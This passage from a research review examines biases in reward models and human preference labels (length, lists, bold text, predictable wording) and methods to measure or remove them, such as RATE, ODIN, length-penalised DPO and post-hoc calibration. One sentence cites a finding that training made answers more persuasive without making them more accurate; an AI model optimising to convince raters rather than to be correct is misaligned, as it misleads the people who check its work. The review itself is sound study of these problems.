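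The number of pairs that bear on a feature probably matters more than the total number of pairs. Tens of thousands of pairs can leave a preference for "freedom" in place, while a hundred were enough to create one for lists. Those hundred added pairs were all about lists, whereas people comparing two chatbot answers rarely choose between love and freedom. If so, the starting model should have little influence on how a reward model scores lists and length, which differ in a large share of ordinary pairs. It should have more influence on features that the labels rarely test, or that vary only together with quality.

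*RewardBench 2* (2025) tested whole answers and found that reward models rank those written by their own starting model, or by one from the same family, slightly higher than other reward models do. This held when the researchers separated the reward models by training data. But reward models trained on preference data from Tulu, a family of open models, also ranked Tulu's answers higher than those trained on Skywork did. Both the starting model and the labels therefore affected the rankings in this test, though the comparison doesn't show which properties of the answers were responsible.

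### Do language models favour what they can predict?

A model usually finds its own text easy to predict, so a taste for predictable text could explain why reward models lean towards their starting model's answers. Most of the research on this concerns LLM judges, not reward models. In 2024, Wataoka and colleagues found that such judges give higher scores than people do to text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it, as Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) report in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*

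If predictability were the whole explanation, each judge should favour its own text over text by other models. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, looked for this in the results of an experiment by Laurito and colleagues, in which five language models chose between human and AI-written descriptions of products, scientific papers and films. Each model had written one set of the descriptions. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time.

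However, the models showed no clear extra preference for their own writing. Żatuchin estimates this preference at 1.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from −0.8 to 4.6. Different language models may find much the same text predictable, so a preference for predictable text could look like a shared preference for AI writing. But the models could also be responding to something else AI descriptions have in common, such as enthusiasm or a tidy structure.

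Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether judges acquire the preference for predictable text during training. They used two families of seven-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, which have public versions from each training stage. Every version wrote very short stories and then judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. The researchers measured predictability with a base model, the same way the HelpSteer study measured typicality. They put the writing prompt before each story, because otherwise short stories look less predictable than they are. They estimated how a judge's choice depended on the difference in predictability, holding length constant.

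Training made the stories more predictable. Measured by a base model from the other family, stories by the trained versions of OLMo-2 were 7% to 9% less surprising per token, and those by the trained versions of Zephyr were 24% to 25% less surprising. Training changed the judges much less. On an average pair, the OLMo-2 base model was about 2.3 percentage points more likely to choose the more predictable story as the better one, and the final version about 2.8 points. Zephyr's base and final versions both leaned slightly towards the less predictable story. Only the estimate for the OLMo-2 base model was clearly different from zero.

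The experiment used only ten writing prompts, so it could have missed a moderate change. Nik Khah and Bahreini calculate that a judge's preference for the predictable story could have grown by up to 2.7 points on an average pair and about 5 points on the widest. OLMo-2's small preference could therefore have doubled undetected. The HelpSteer estimate of typicality bias implies that raters would favour the more predictable text by about 6 points for a gap of the same size, although those texts were answers, not stories.

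The results give little support to the idea that the judges learned to prefer predictable writing from either labels or pretraining. A preference learned from labels should have grown when the judges trained on preference pairs. If it came from pretraining, both base models should have had it, but only one did, and only slightly. Reward models might still behave differently, since developers train them directly to reproduce the labels.

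The stories in each pair also came from different stages of training, so a preference for predictable stories would be hard to distinguish from a preference for stories from certain stages. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to produce pairs from a single model. Asking it for an improbable story didn't make the stories less predictable. Making its word choices more random did, but one of the four stories they then read contradicted itself about whether a river was on a map, and they preferred the ordinary story in all four pairs. They also tried choosing the less predictable of two ordinary stories, but two of the four stories chosen this way made little sense. A judge may prefer the predictable stories in such pairs only because the others are worse.

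### Telling the two sources apart

The most useful experiment so far is the one that trained different starting models on the same labels. It would be more informative with several sets of labels as well. A researcher could train a reward model on every combination, measure how much each one values a feature such as bold text, and estimate

value of the feature = average + effect of the starting model + effect of the labels

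If reward models built on Gemma score bold text higher regardless of the labels they learn from, the difference comes from Gemma, whereas if all the reward models trained on Arena votes score it higher, it comes from the votes. Some of this work would take little effort, because Christian and colleagues have published the reward models from their experiment. Anyone could test whether those models favour frequent words, lists or bold text, as well as love and freedom.

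Comparing reward models built on different starting models, however, reveals only the biases on which those starting models differ. If Gemma, Llama and Qwen all favour common phrasing because they learned from similar text, a reward model built on any of them will favour it too, and the estimated effect of the starting model will be zero. Ferrara and colleagues proved that votes have the same limitation for tastes that raters share.

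Labels with a known bias would avoid this problem. A researcher could make a few thousand counterfactual pairs in which one version has a list, then train two reward models from the same starting model, one on labels that always favour the list and the other on the opposite labels. If the effects of the starting model (u) and the labels (v) add up, the first reward model's preference for lists is u + v and the second's is u − v, so their average is u. Random labels would give another estimate of u, because the loss is then lowest when both versions score equally, and any preference that remains after training must come from something other than the labels.

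Neither design would show whether raters who favour lists are making a mistake. Raters might favour lists because they find them easier to use, and a reward model could learn that preference just as accurately as a mistaken one.

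## Can surface effects be separated from quality?

Removing surface effects from a reward first requires deciding which effects of style are unwanted. Clear instructions for descaling a kettle make the user more likely to succeed, so raters who prefer the clearer of two equally accurate answers have judged well. In a birthday poem or a letter of condolence, a pleasant style is much of what the user asked for.

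However, if the form asks which answer is correct, the same preference is a mistake, because tidy headings don't make a wrong descaling step right. A rater who marks an answer as more accurate because it is tidier hasn't judged its accuracy, even if the answer could fairly be called "more helpful".

A middle position is that the answer depends on the task and on what raters would still think after reflection. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) builds this into its target, the "deliberative reward", which is the evaluation that the developer wants a person to make after taking in all the relevant information. On this definition, a preference for bold text counts as part of quality if raters would keep it after reading both answers carefully and learning that they contain the same steps. The definition is hard to apply because ordinary rating forms collect only the first reaction.

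### When readers like what they say they dislike

Miletić and Falk (2026) collected ratings and opinions in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* They took paragraphs from 3,000 papers on language technology that predate ChatGPT and had GPT-3.5 improve each paragraph with a prompt of the kind researchers use, such as "Please polish the following text". Twenty researchers in the field then compared 200 edited paragraphs with the originals, with two people judging each pair.

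Readers preferred the edited version most strongly for clarity, by 0.38 standard deviations, followed by excitement, by 0.26. If the ratings follow a bell curve, readers favoured the edited text for clarity in about 65% of comparisons. The preferences for authenticity and trustworthiness were only 0.12 and 0.10, and the trustworthiness result could be due to chance.

Miletić and Falk interviewed five of the participants afterwards and heard generally negative opinions of LLM writing. These opinions don't necessarily contradict the ratings, because a reader can find one edited paragraph clearer and still dislike a journal in which every paragraph uses the same words. The ratings also came from twenty people, and the five interviewed may have been among those who clearly favoured the human text on authenticity and trustworthiness.

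The edits also changed content. GPT-3.5 often removed references when it improved a text, which makes a paragraph smoother but less useful to a scientist who wants to check it. Readers might withdraw their vote if they learned that a citation had been removed. A developer could reasonably use the clarity ratings to train a tool that polishes sentences, but using them to train one that writes literature reviews could reward it for removing evidence.

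### Two worlds with the same votes

Suppose the developer has decided what counts as quality and now looks at 1,000 preference pairs. In each pair, only one answer uses bold text. Each pair has one vote, and the bold answer won 600 times.

In one scenario, voters ignore bold text, but better answers use more of it. The answer with more bold text is the better one in 700 of 1,000 pairs. Voters pick the better answer 75% of the time, so answers with more bold text get 525 votes from those pairs and 75 from the other 300, or 60% of all votes. In another scenario, the two answers in every pair are equally good, and 60% of voters choose the one with more bold text because they like how it looks.

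| | Bold accompanies quality | Bold sways voters |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the bold answer is better | 700 | 0 |
| Votes for the bold answer | 600 | 600 |
| Votes for the bold answer if a coin toss decides which answer gets the bold text | 500 | 600 |

A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the votes gives bold answers an advantage of 0.41 in both worlds. Subtracting 0.41 from the reward of every bold answer would correct the rewards in the second world. In the first world, it would make bold and plain answers look equally good on average, although the bold answer is better in seven pairs out of ten.

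More votes on each pair would help a little. In the first world, 75% of voters would choose the bold answer in some pairs and 25% in the others, whereas in the second world 60% would choose it in every pair. But voters might like bold text in long answers and find it gaudy in short ones. If 700 of the pairs were long, this preference could produce the same 75% and 25% split without any difference in quality.

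A formula from Pukdee and colleagues makes it easier to see why the reasons for a vote disappear. It applies when the winning and losing answers to a prompt are statistically independent of each other. The Bradley–Terry score is then

r(x, y) = log [p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x)]

where p₊ is how common answer y is among the winners and p₋ is how common it is among the losers. If 55% of winning answers and 45% of losing answers use bold text, a bold answer scores 0.40 more than a plain one, which again means winning 60% of the votes between them. Only the frequencies enter the formula.

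### Differences that raters overlook

An even vote is ambiguous too. Xing writes the log-odds of a vote as

ℓ = η + βΔ

Here Δ is the difference in deliberative reward, β is how much of that difference the rater notices, and η is a default, such as a liking for familiar formats. A 50–50 vote can mean that the answers are equally good (Δ = 0) or that nobody noticed the difference (β = 0). Xing proves that if the defaults can take any value, every possible set of quality scores fits the votes perfectly. A consistent taste for familiar formats also fits the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so a good fit doesn't show that raters lack this taste.

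Uneven attention can produce a wrong ranking even when the majority picks the better answer in every pair. Suppose there are three answers about descaling, A, B and C, and each pair gets 100 votes. A is the best answer and C is the worst.

| Pairing | Votes |
|---|---|
| A against B | 60–40 |
| A against C | 60–40 |
| B against C | 88–12 |

A has 120 votes in total and B has 128. When every pairing has the same number of votes, the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their totals, so B comes first. This could happen if B and C were both numbered lists, making C's missing step obvious, while A was a paragraph and harder to compare with either.

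Xing looked for inconsistencies of this kind in 15,001 Arena votes between 32 language models. About 4.2% of the variation in the pairwise results was cyclic, meaning that no single score per model could reproduce it. If each model had a single score and votes varied randomly around it, the cyclic share would average 2.5% and would reach the observed level less than 1% of the time. The evidence weakened when Xing counted ties as half wins (p = 0.06). Combining votes from different people and prompts can also create cycles, so the result doesn't show that attention was the cause.

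### What regression leaves in

Style control is meant to separate surface effects from quality by regression. This works only if the data contain answers in which style and quality don't follow their usual correlation. For example, if complete answers are nearly always long, few votes can be used to estimate how much raters value a short, complete answer.

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* shows how such overlap harms a reward model. Its experiment computes preference labels from UltraFeedback scores using a known rule, which gives truthfulness a quarter of the weight and instruction-following three quarters. It then compares models trained on sets of pairs in which the two scores are more or less correlated.

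| Correlation in training | Accuracy with the same correlation | Accuracy with a negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The models hardly got worse on familiar kinds of pairs as the correlation increased, so an ordinary test would have missed the problem. The correlation is 0.63 in the full UltraFeedback dataset. More data would help here because some training pairs still broke the pattern, but no amount of data would help if the correlation were perfect.

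Adjusting for more of the text can make the overlap problem worse. Two answers with the same text also have the same formatting, so a regression that adjusts for the whole text has no formatting differences left to compare. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022) proposes adjusting instead for a learned summary that keeps the information needed to account for confounding but discards enough to leave comparable texts. The result then depends on what the summary keeps, and *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) warns that leaving out relevant language can bias the estimated effect of the part under study.

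Quality is harder to measure than bold text, and an imperfect measure removes only some of the confounding. Take a simple linear case in which ratings depend on quality alone, but bold text has a correlation c with quality. A researcher adjusts for a quality score with reliability k, the share of its variation that reflects real quality. The share of the false effect that survives is

(1 − k) / (1 − kc²)

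With a correlation of 0.5 and a reliability of 0.7, 36% of the false effect remains. Collecting more ratings narrows the margin of error without reducing this bias, so an effect that doesn't exist eventually looks highly significant. In simulations, Westfall and Yarkoni (2016, *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*) found that the rate of such false positives can approach 100% and is highest with large samples and moderately reliable measures. The HelpSteer estimate of typicality bias may have this problem because it adjusts for raters' correctness scores.

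Asking people how smoothly an answer reads, and adjusting for that, could remove some of their judgement of correctness, because a fluency rating partly reflects what the rater believes. In the experiments in *Truth feels easy*, which had 712 participants in total, people found statements easier to read when they knew them to be true. The difference between true and false statements disappeared when people didn't know which were true.

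The remaining difficulty is that bold text may itself make an answer better. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* points out that reversing the direction of effect between two causes can leave every correlation unchanged. Suppose bold text adds 0.41 to an answer's score with voters, 0.25 by helping them find the right step and 0.16 through its looks. Style control, which has no measure of quality, removes the whole 0.41 and undervalues the answer by 0.25. If the regression included a perfect measure of quality, the coefficient for bold text would be 0.16, which is the part that should be removed. A loss like this may be one reason style control didn't bring the French rankings closer to benchmarks.

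### Let a coin decide

An arena could separate the two worlds by randomising the formatting, as in the last row of the table of votes. The site keeps the wording of both answers and tosses a coin for each to decide whether to show it with bold text. Better models then no longer get more bold text than worse ones, so any advantage that answers with bold text still have must come from the bold text itself.

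About 200 votes on pairs that differ in bold text would give an experiment an 80% chance of distinguishing a 60% win rate from 50%. Detecting a win rate of 52.6%, the figure for bold text in the French regression, would take about 2,900. Compar:IA collects far more votes than that, so sample size is not the obstacle. Randomising the formatting of two different answers would be better than showing the same answer twice with different formatting, because voters who see identical wording can guess what the experiment is testing.

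Randomly assigning bold text shows how much it changes votes, but not whether the change is justified. To test that, researchers need questions with known answers. For example, raters might approve 70% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones in plain text, and bold text could raise or lower either rate.

| | Correct answers approved | Incorrect answers approved | Right judgements overall |
|---|---|---|---|
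| Plain text | 70% | 40% | 65% |
| Bold text, if it only sways raters | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| Bold text, if it helps them read | 80% | 30% | 75% |

The last column assumes equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. An experiment that used only correct answers would show the same ten-point rise in either case. Wen and colleagues knew which answers were wrong, so they could show that training had made answers more persuasive but not more accurate. Nobody can make the same check for a poem. For practical advice, researchers could ask people to follow it and count how many remember to rinse the kettle.

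Decision times might add information that votes lack. Xing analysed an older experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Decisions took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Decision time therefore carries some information about the size of the difference, which a single choice barely shows. This may not help with hidden errors, though, because a rater who never notices that a step is missing has no reason to hesitate over it.

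### Rewriting an answer twice

Software can add bold text without changing the words, but changing an answer's tone or length means rewriting it. Language models can do this easily, though they tend to make other changes too, such as correcting typos. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) explain why comparing two rewrites with each other, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, can cancel the effects of many of these unintended changes.

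Suppose a reward model scores a list 0.5 points higher than a paragraph and adds 2 points to any answer without typos. The original answer is a list with typos.

| Version | Score from the list | Score from clean spelling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original list, with typos | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First rewrite, as a paragraph | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Second rewrite, as a list again | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that a list lowers the score by 1.5 points. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, a gain of 0.5 points, because neither has spelling errors. RATE compares the two rewrites for many answers and averages the differences. If an answer starts as a paragraph, RATE rewrites it as a list and then back into a paragraph.

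Reber and colleagues tested RATE on a feature that shouldn't matter, whether a film review begins with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that began with one. In one example, the reward model gave the misspelt original −7.6. GPT-4o changed the opening from "It was great" to "Great" and corrected the spelling, which raised the score to −5.6. When it put "It was" back, the score stayed at −5.6. With only the first rewrite, the researchers would have attributed a two-point loss to the opening vowel. As they added more typos, the estimates from single rewrites and from simple averages moved further below zero, while RATE's estimates stayed close to zero.

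Another review shows that an unintended change can affect the meaning and still cancel out when two rewrites are compared. GPT-4o changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend" to make it start with a vowel, and when asked to undo this, it wrote "My ex-girlfriend". The couple had separated in both rewrites, so the comparison between them was fair.

In a further test, Reber and colleagues measured how much a review's length affected the output of a classifier that detects whether the review is positive. They selected reviews so that long ones were increasingly likely to be positive. The effect estimated by the simple average grew, but RATE's estimate again stayed near zero.

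Simple averages gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness in several reward models that had done well on RewardBench. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported length bias may come from how people have measured it. But even a smaller effect can be too large, as the reward models Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured longer answers far more than people did, even when both versions were rewrites.

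### What a rewrite can't hold fixed

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is correct on average under two conditions. Unintended changes must be equally likely in both directions, and their effect on the score must add to the effect of the feature. Correcting typos meets the first condition if GPT-4o does it every time. Changing length probably doesn't, because lengthening an answer requires adding content. A model asked for longer descaling instructions may add a warning about hot vinegar, then delete the warning when asked for a shorter version. The two rewrites would then differ in the warning as well as in length, and RATE would include the warning's value in the effect of length.

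The method also works only for features that a rewriter can change. Reber and colleagues judge whether the rewrites are good enough by reading them, since there is no correct rewrite to compare them with. GPT-4o wrote both versions in the comparison, so the result may not hold for the rougher text that people write.

Some features of a text rarely occur without others. *Text-Transport* (2023) gives the example of optimism, which nearly always comes with positive emotion. An optimistic text without positive emotion is hard to imagine, so the paper estimates the effect of the two together. Familiar wording also tends to come with other features, such as ease of reading and an ordinary tone.

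Typicality is even harder to separate from quality. A base model gives each answer to a given prompt a single probability, so changing an answer's typicality means changing its words, and synonyms seldom mean exactly the same thing. Miletić and Falk found that in older papers "utilize" tended to mean using something to its full potential, while in recent ones it often just means "use". Replacing "use" with "utilize" might therefore change the meaning for one reader and only the tone for another.

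An experimenter can vary familiarity without changing the text being rated by giving two groups of raters different styles to read beforehand. Ideally, the styles would differ in a convention where neither option is better, such as whether safety warnings come before or after the steps.

Researchers could do the same with reward models. They could train two copies of a base model on the same instructions, with the warnings first for one copy and last for the other. After training both copies on identical preference pairs, they could use them to score the same texts and check whether each gives higher scores to the order used in its first round of training.

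Even this would leave open whether a preference for the familiar order is simply a bias. People who are used to finding warnings at the top may notice sooner when one is missing, which would make that order more useful to them.

### What the proofs can promise

Several recent papers prove that reward models could recover the right quantity from preference data under certain assumptions. The significance of these proofs depends largely on how the papers define that quantity.

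*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* sets out conditions under which ordinary votes reveal how people would choose between any two answers. Each recorded vote must be the one the person would have cast on that pair, hidden differences between people must not affect which pairs they see, and every combination of relevant features must have some chance of appearing. A randomised experiment can meet these conditions, but the reward it recovers reflects whatever influences votes. In the world where bold text sways people without improving the answer, the experiment would correctly find that bold text is worth 0.41 to them. When the conditions hold, a developer can avoid mistaking a model's skill for a taste among voters, but could still mistake that taste for quality.

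The paper also simulated what happens without randomisation. Some raters judged helpfulness and saw only requests for help, while others judged harmlessness and saw only attempts to provoke harmful answers. When tested on the opposite combinations, all three reward models were right just under 55% of the time. Accuracy rose when the training data included some of these combinations.

More informative labels can resolve some ambiguities. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) models each answer's reward as a bell curve with a mean and a spread. Votes alone can't determine both, because doubling every mean and every spread leaves the predicted votes the same. Adding labels for whether each answer meets each of two fixed standards makes both identifiable. However, someone who likes lists is probably also more likely to call a list acceptable, so the recovered mean would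 still include that preference.

Other papers try to remove unwanted features directly. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* assumes that relevant and irrelevant factors can be separated, and leaves stronger guarantees to future work. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove more in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, showing that their method can recover everything in the text that is statistically independent of an unwanted feature, such as length, if a developer can label that feature and it varies enough.

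Independence is a strict requirement. If longer answers tend to be more complete, completeness isn't independent of length, and the method may discard it. The proof therefore covers cases where the feature is unrelated to quality, but not cases where it accompanies quality or contributes to it.

Ng and colleagues tested this version on answers to factual questions. During training, they added "Yes, you are right." to answers so that the phrase was linked to correct ones, and they then changed how strong that link was. At worst, their reward model was right 63% of the time, compared with 47% for an ordinary one built on the same small language model, which is a clear improvement but still not far above guessing.

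A second theorem uses disagreement between raters instead of the label. Suppose one rater is swayed by length and accuracy, and another by emoji and accuracy. Under further assumptions, including that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of the factors, the method can recover what the raters have in common, which here is accuracy. It also requires that every rater cares about every part of quality and that no bias is shared by all of them. If they all liked tidy lists, the method would keep tidiness along with accuracy, and if one of them never checked the facts, it would lose accuracy. Ng and colleagues didn't test this version in their experiments.

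## What reduces the bias?

Collecting more votes on each pair cancels out noise, but it doesn't remove a bias that raters share. In the kettle example, each rater has a 62% chance of picking the numbered list over an equally good paragraph. If a developer keeps only the majority verdict of several independent raters, the list wins more often as the number of raters grows.

| Raters per pair | How often the majority picks the list |
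|---|---|
| 1 | 62% |
| 3 | 68% |
| 11 | 80% |
| 101 | 99% |

A reward model trained on single votes would score the list about 0.5 higher than the paragraph. A model trained on the majority verdicts of 101 raters would score it nearly 5 higher, although the raters' taste is the same. Training on every individual vote avoids this exaggeration, but the extra votes only make the estimate of the 0.5 gap more precise without reducing it.

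Taking the majority vote of many raters helps when they respond to quality. If each rater has a 62% chance of picking the better answer, a majority of 101 picks it 99% of the time. But suppose the paragraph is better by 0.3, because the list leaves out a step, and raters favour the list's appearance by 0.5. Each rater then picks the list 55% of the time, and a majority of 101 picks it about 84% of the time. To fix this, a developer has to change what raters respond to.

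### Asking better questions

Narrower instructions may help a little, but they don't eliminate the bias. Attractive faces seemed to sway Mannering's participants less when they were asked about fidelity than when they were asked about aesthetic preference. However, confident wording discouraged Park's participants from reporting errors even though they were asked about errors directly.

Scoring correctness and style separately might stop raters' liking for tidy layout from affecting the correctness score, but only if they can tell what is correct, and Wu and Aji's crowd workers mostly couldn't. One score can also influence another, as when Hosking's raters reported more factual errors in answers that were merely off topic.

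The experts in the same experiment noticed many more errors but preferred longer answers just as much. Experts may therefore be worth their cost for labelling factual accuracy, but less so for removing the preference for long answers.

It isn't clear how much extra time would help, since Wen's experiment kept the same time limit throughout.

The evidence that written reasons reduce the bias is also indirect. In Hosking's study, raters' overall scores matched the errors more closely when they had to look for errors first. Writing a reason before ranking could have a similar effect, since a rater must notice a missing step to mention it. A reason written after ranking may only justify the choice.

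Reasons can also serve as training data. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, asked people which of two options they preferred and which features mattered to the choice. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so the model can also score each feature separately. It then minimises

(1 − w) · loss on the choices + w · loss on the feature preferences

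where w sets how much the feature preferences count. Peng and colleagues also treat any feature that a person doesn't mention as irrelevant to that choice, and swap it between the two options to make new pairs. Suppose a rater prefers a complete list to an incomplete paragraph and says that completeness decided it. The method adds a pair in which a complete paragraph beats an incomplete list. A reward model trained on both pairs can't explain the choices by formatting.

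In tasks about picking mushrooms and booking flights, this worked better than learning only from the choices or only from the swapped features, and it didn't significantly increase people's effort. Both tasks have a short list of features that software can swap exactly, but swapping completeness and formatting between two chatbot answers would mean rewriting them. Raters may also not know what swayed them. If the two kettle answers are equally good and a rater who liked the list says it seemed more complete, the added pair will teach the reward model a difference in quality that doesn't exist.

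### Matching the style of the answers

A developer could instead show raters only pairs with the same formatting and similar length. Then s_A − s_B is zero in the formula for the kettle answers, so the surface term can't affect the vote. The method works only for features that the developer thinks to match.

If the two answers in every pair have the same formatting, the labels contain no information about how much formatting should matter, and the reward model may keep whatever formatting preference its starting model had. To correct this, the developer would have to add pairs with the same words in different formats and label them as ties.

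*ODIN* (2024), a paper on length bias, reports that Singhal and colleagues made early attempts to reduce this bias with several changes to the training pairs, including balancing their lengths. The changes either made the reward model less accurate or left its scores clearly correlated with length.

### Annotators who take shortcuts

Raters who skim probably depend most on surface features, so a developer might identify these raters and drop their labels. *Cascading Biases* (Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar, 2022) studied how annotators' shortcuts affect trained models, though its annotators wrote questions instead of rating answers. On a crowdsourcing site, 73 people wrote 1,225 multiple-choice questions about Wikipedia passages. The researchers recorded signs of low effort, such as working quickly, typing little, copying phrases from the passage and putting the correct answer first. People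 who showed more of these signs tended to do worse on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, which suggests the signs reflect a habit of taking shortcuts.

Malaviya and colleagues then trained one question-answering model on questions by the third of annotators who took the most shortcuts, and another on the same number of questions by randomly chosen annotators. When they ranked annotators by all the signs of shortcuts combined, the first model answered 83.4% of the remaining questions correctly and the second 86.9%. The gap was about three points when they ranked annotators only by speed or only by copying, but there was no gap when they ranked them only by how much they reused their own wording.

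The test questions may account for part of the gap. The model trained on shortcut-takers' data was tested on questions by more careful annotators, which the study found harder to answer with simple tricks such as matching words. Annotators did not take more shortcuts on long passages or late in the task, so the researchers found no easy way to predict shortcuts. But each annotator was supposed to write at most 32 questions, so this is weak evidence about people who rate answers for months.

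A preference dataset could record similar signs of carelessness, such as how fast each rater votes and how often they choose the longer answer. The second sign is ambiguous because a rater who often chooses longer answers may have read them and found them more informative. Dropping careless raters also can't remove a taste that careful raters share.

### Two scores, one for length

Other methods accept the labels as they are and change the training. Most of the early ones target length, which software can count exactly. The method in *ODIN* gives the reward model two outputs in its last layer, a quality score r_Q and a length score r_L. It minimises

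L = −log σ[(r_Q + r_L)_chosen − (r_Q + r_L)_rejected] + λ₁(|ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length)) + λ₂|W_Q · W_L|

Here ρ is the correlation across a batch of answers, and W_Q and W_L are the weights that turn the model's internal state into each score. The first term trains the sum of the two scores to predict the raters' choices. The second pushes r_Q's correlation with length towards 0 and r_L's towards 1. The third discourages the two scores from relying on the same internal features. The length score can then account for the part of the choices that length predicts. After training, the developer discards r_L and optimises only r_Q.

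The experiment used about 22,000 human comparisons and Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023.

| | Ordinary reward model | ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between score and length (Kendall's τ) | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Agreement with raters, all test pairs | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Agreement when raters chose the longer answer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Agreement when raters chose the shorter answer | 39.3% | 45.4% |

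Overall agreement fell by less than a point, but it fell by more than four points on pairs in which raters chose the longer answer. Some of those longer answers were presumably better because they contained more.

The table also shows that a reward model's scores can have a near-zero correlation with length while the model still favours longer answers. Raters chose the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. The figures imply that the ordinary reward model chose it in about 78% and ODIN in about 73%. The correlation pools answers to different prompts. Good answers to simple questions are short, and high scores for them can offset a preference for the longer of two answers to the same question.

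Eight students compared answers, matched for average length, from models trained with each reward model. They preferred answers from the models trained with ODIN at all three lengths tested, and a simple length penalty helped less.

### A price per token

DPO has no separate reward model to split in two, so *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) changes its objective. It subtracts α|y| from the reward, where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer and α is the price of each token. The ideal model is then proportional to π_ref(y | x) · e^((r − α|y|)/β). Solving for r and putting it into the Bradley–Terry loss gives

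L = −log σ(β log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] + α(|y_w| − |y_l|))

where y_w is the chosen answer and y_l the rejected one. The last term is the only difference from ordinary DPO. When the chosen answer is longer, this term already explains part of the rater's choice, so the model learns less from the pair.

At the start of training, both logarithms are zero, so ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5 in the first update. When α = 0.01 and the answers differ by 100 tokens, the length term changes that weight to 0.27 if the chosen answer is longer and to 0.73 if it is shorter. A developer has to choose α, and the penalty is the same for a token of padding as for a token of the rinsing step.

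The paper reports better results in evaluations that control for length. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) instead changes how DPO calculates the likelihood of long answers. It reports better performance with outputs 10% to 40% shorter, which suggests that much of the extra length was padding.

### Correcting the scores afterwards

A developer can also leave the reward model alone and adjust its scores, much as Mannering and colleagues did for attractive faces. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) estimates the average score ĝ of answers of each length and subtracts it:

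corrected score = r(x, y) − ĝ(|y|)

The method estimates ĝ, the part of the score attributed to length, by fitting a line to the scores of answers of similar length, giving the closest ones the most weight. It needs no retraining and allows the bonus for length to level off as answers get longer. But it treats the average relationship between score and length as bias, so it also subtracts any differences in quality that correlate with length.

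Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested this correction on five reward models, four of them state of the art. On a set of general requests, it reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But when they compared answers to the same prompt, the four stronger models now favoured shorter answers, and three of them had a stronger correlation with length than before the correction. On mathematics problems, all five favoured longer answers, and the four stronger ones did so more than before. When one of the corrected models chose among several solutions, its accuracy fell by 3.6 points.

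A straight-line correction for length can create a bias against longer answers where there was none. Suppose a simple question has answers of 50 and 100 words, which both score 1, and a harder question has answers of 250 and 300 words, which both score 2. Length doesn't affect the score within either question. Across all four answers, however, the score rises by about 0.0047 per word, so the correction subtracts about 0.24 more from the longer answer to each question.

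Developers can also correct the reward model's internal state. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses linear probes to find the direction in that state that corresponds to a feature such as length or expressed confidence, then removes that direction. For an older reward model with a strong length bias, this reduced the rank correlation between score and length on the benchmark RewardBench 2 from 0.61 to 0.07, again measured across different prompts. In tests by Lamparth and colleagues, a correction based on linear probes still improved the selected answers for four of five reward models. As *BiasReducer* (2026) points out, methods that edit a finished reward model apply a fixed correction for a bias identified in advance.

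Reward models can be biased towards a format as well as towards length. Wang, Shi and colleagues, in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe reward models that favour one format whatever the user requests. They add an output that takes only the prompt and learns to predict the average score of its answers, then subtract this prediction. In their example, where a user wants an advertising phrase about healthy eating, the ordinary reward model scores a technology article slightly above an advertisement (−3.01 against −3.15), while the new one scores the advertisement well above the article (−4.19 against −5.76).

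The subtraction can't have reversed the order, because it takes the same amount from the score of every answer to a prompt. If the method caused the change, it must have done so through the extra training term, which pulls the scores of all answers to a prompt towards their average.

### Borrowed answers and planted faults

Correcting for length does not reduce bias toward emoji or stock phrases. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tried to remove surface effects without specifying which features cause them. They assumed that a surface feature is equally appealing whatever the prompt, while quality depends on how well the answer fits the prompt, so they added training pairs that include answers written for other prompts.

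Suppose the dataset also contains two answers about a weekend in Lisbon, one of them with bold text. Under the descaling prompt, both descaling answers beat both Lisbon answers, and the two Lisbon answers tie. A reward model that gives every bold answer a bonus will wrongly score the bold Lisbon answer above the other one, and may also score it above descaling instructions without bold text. Combining each original pair with answers from two other prompts allows 14 new pairs, eight with a winner and six ties.

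This raised the accuracy of a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B from 80.6% to 84.2% on RewardBench, a collection of pairs with agreed winners. Liu and colleagues also used each reward model to train a language model with DPO, and the length-adjusted win rate rose from 33.5% to 52.5%.

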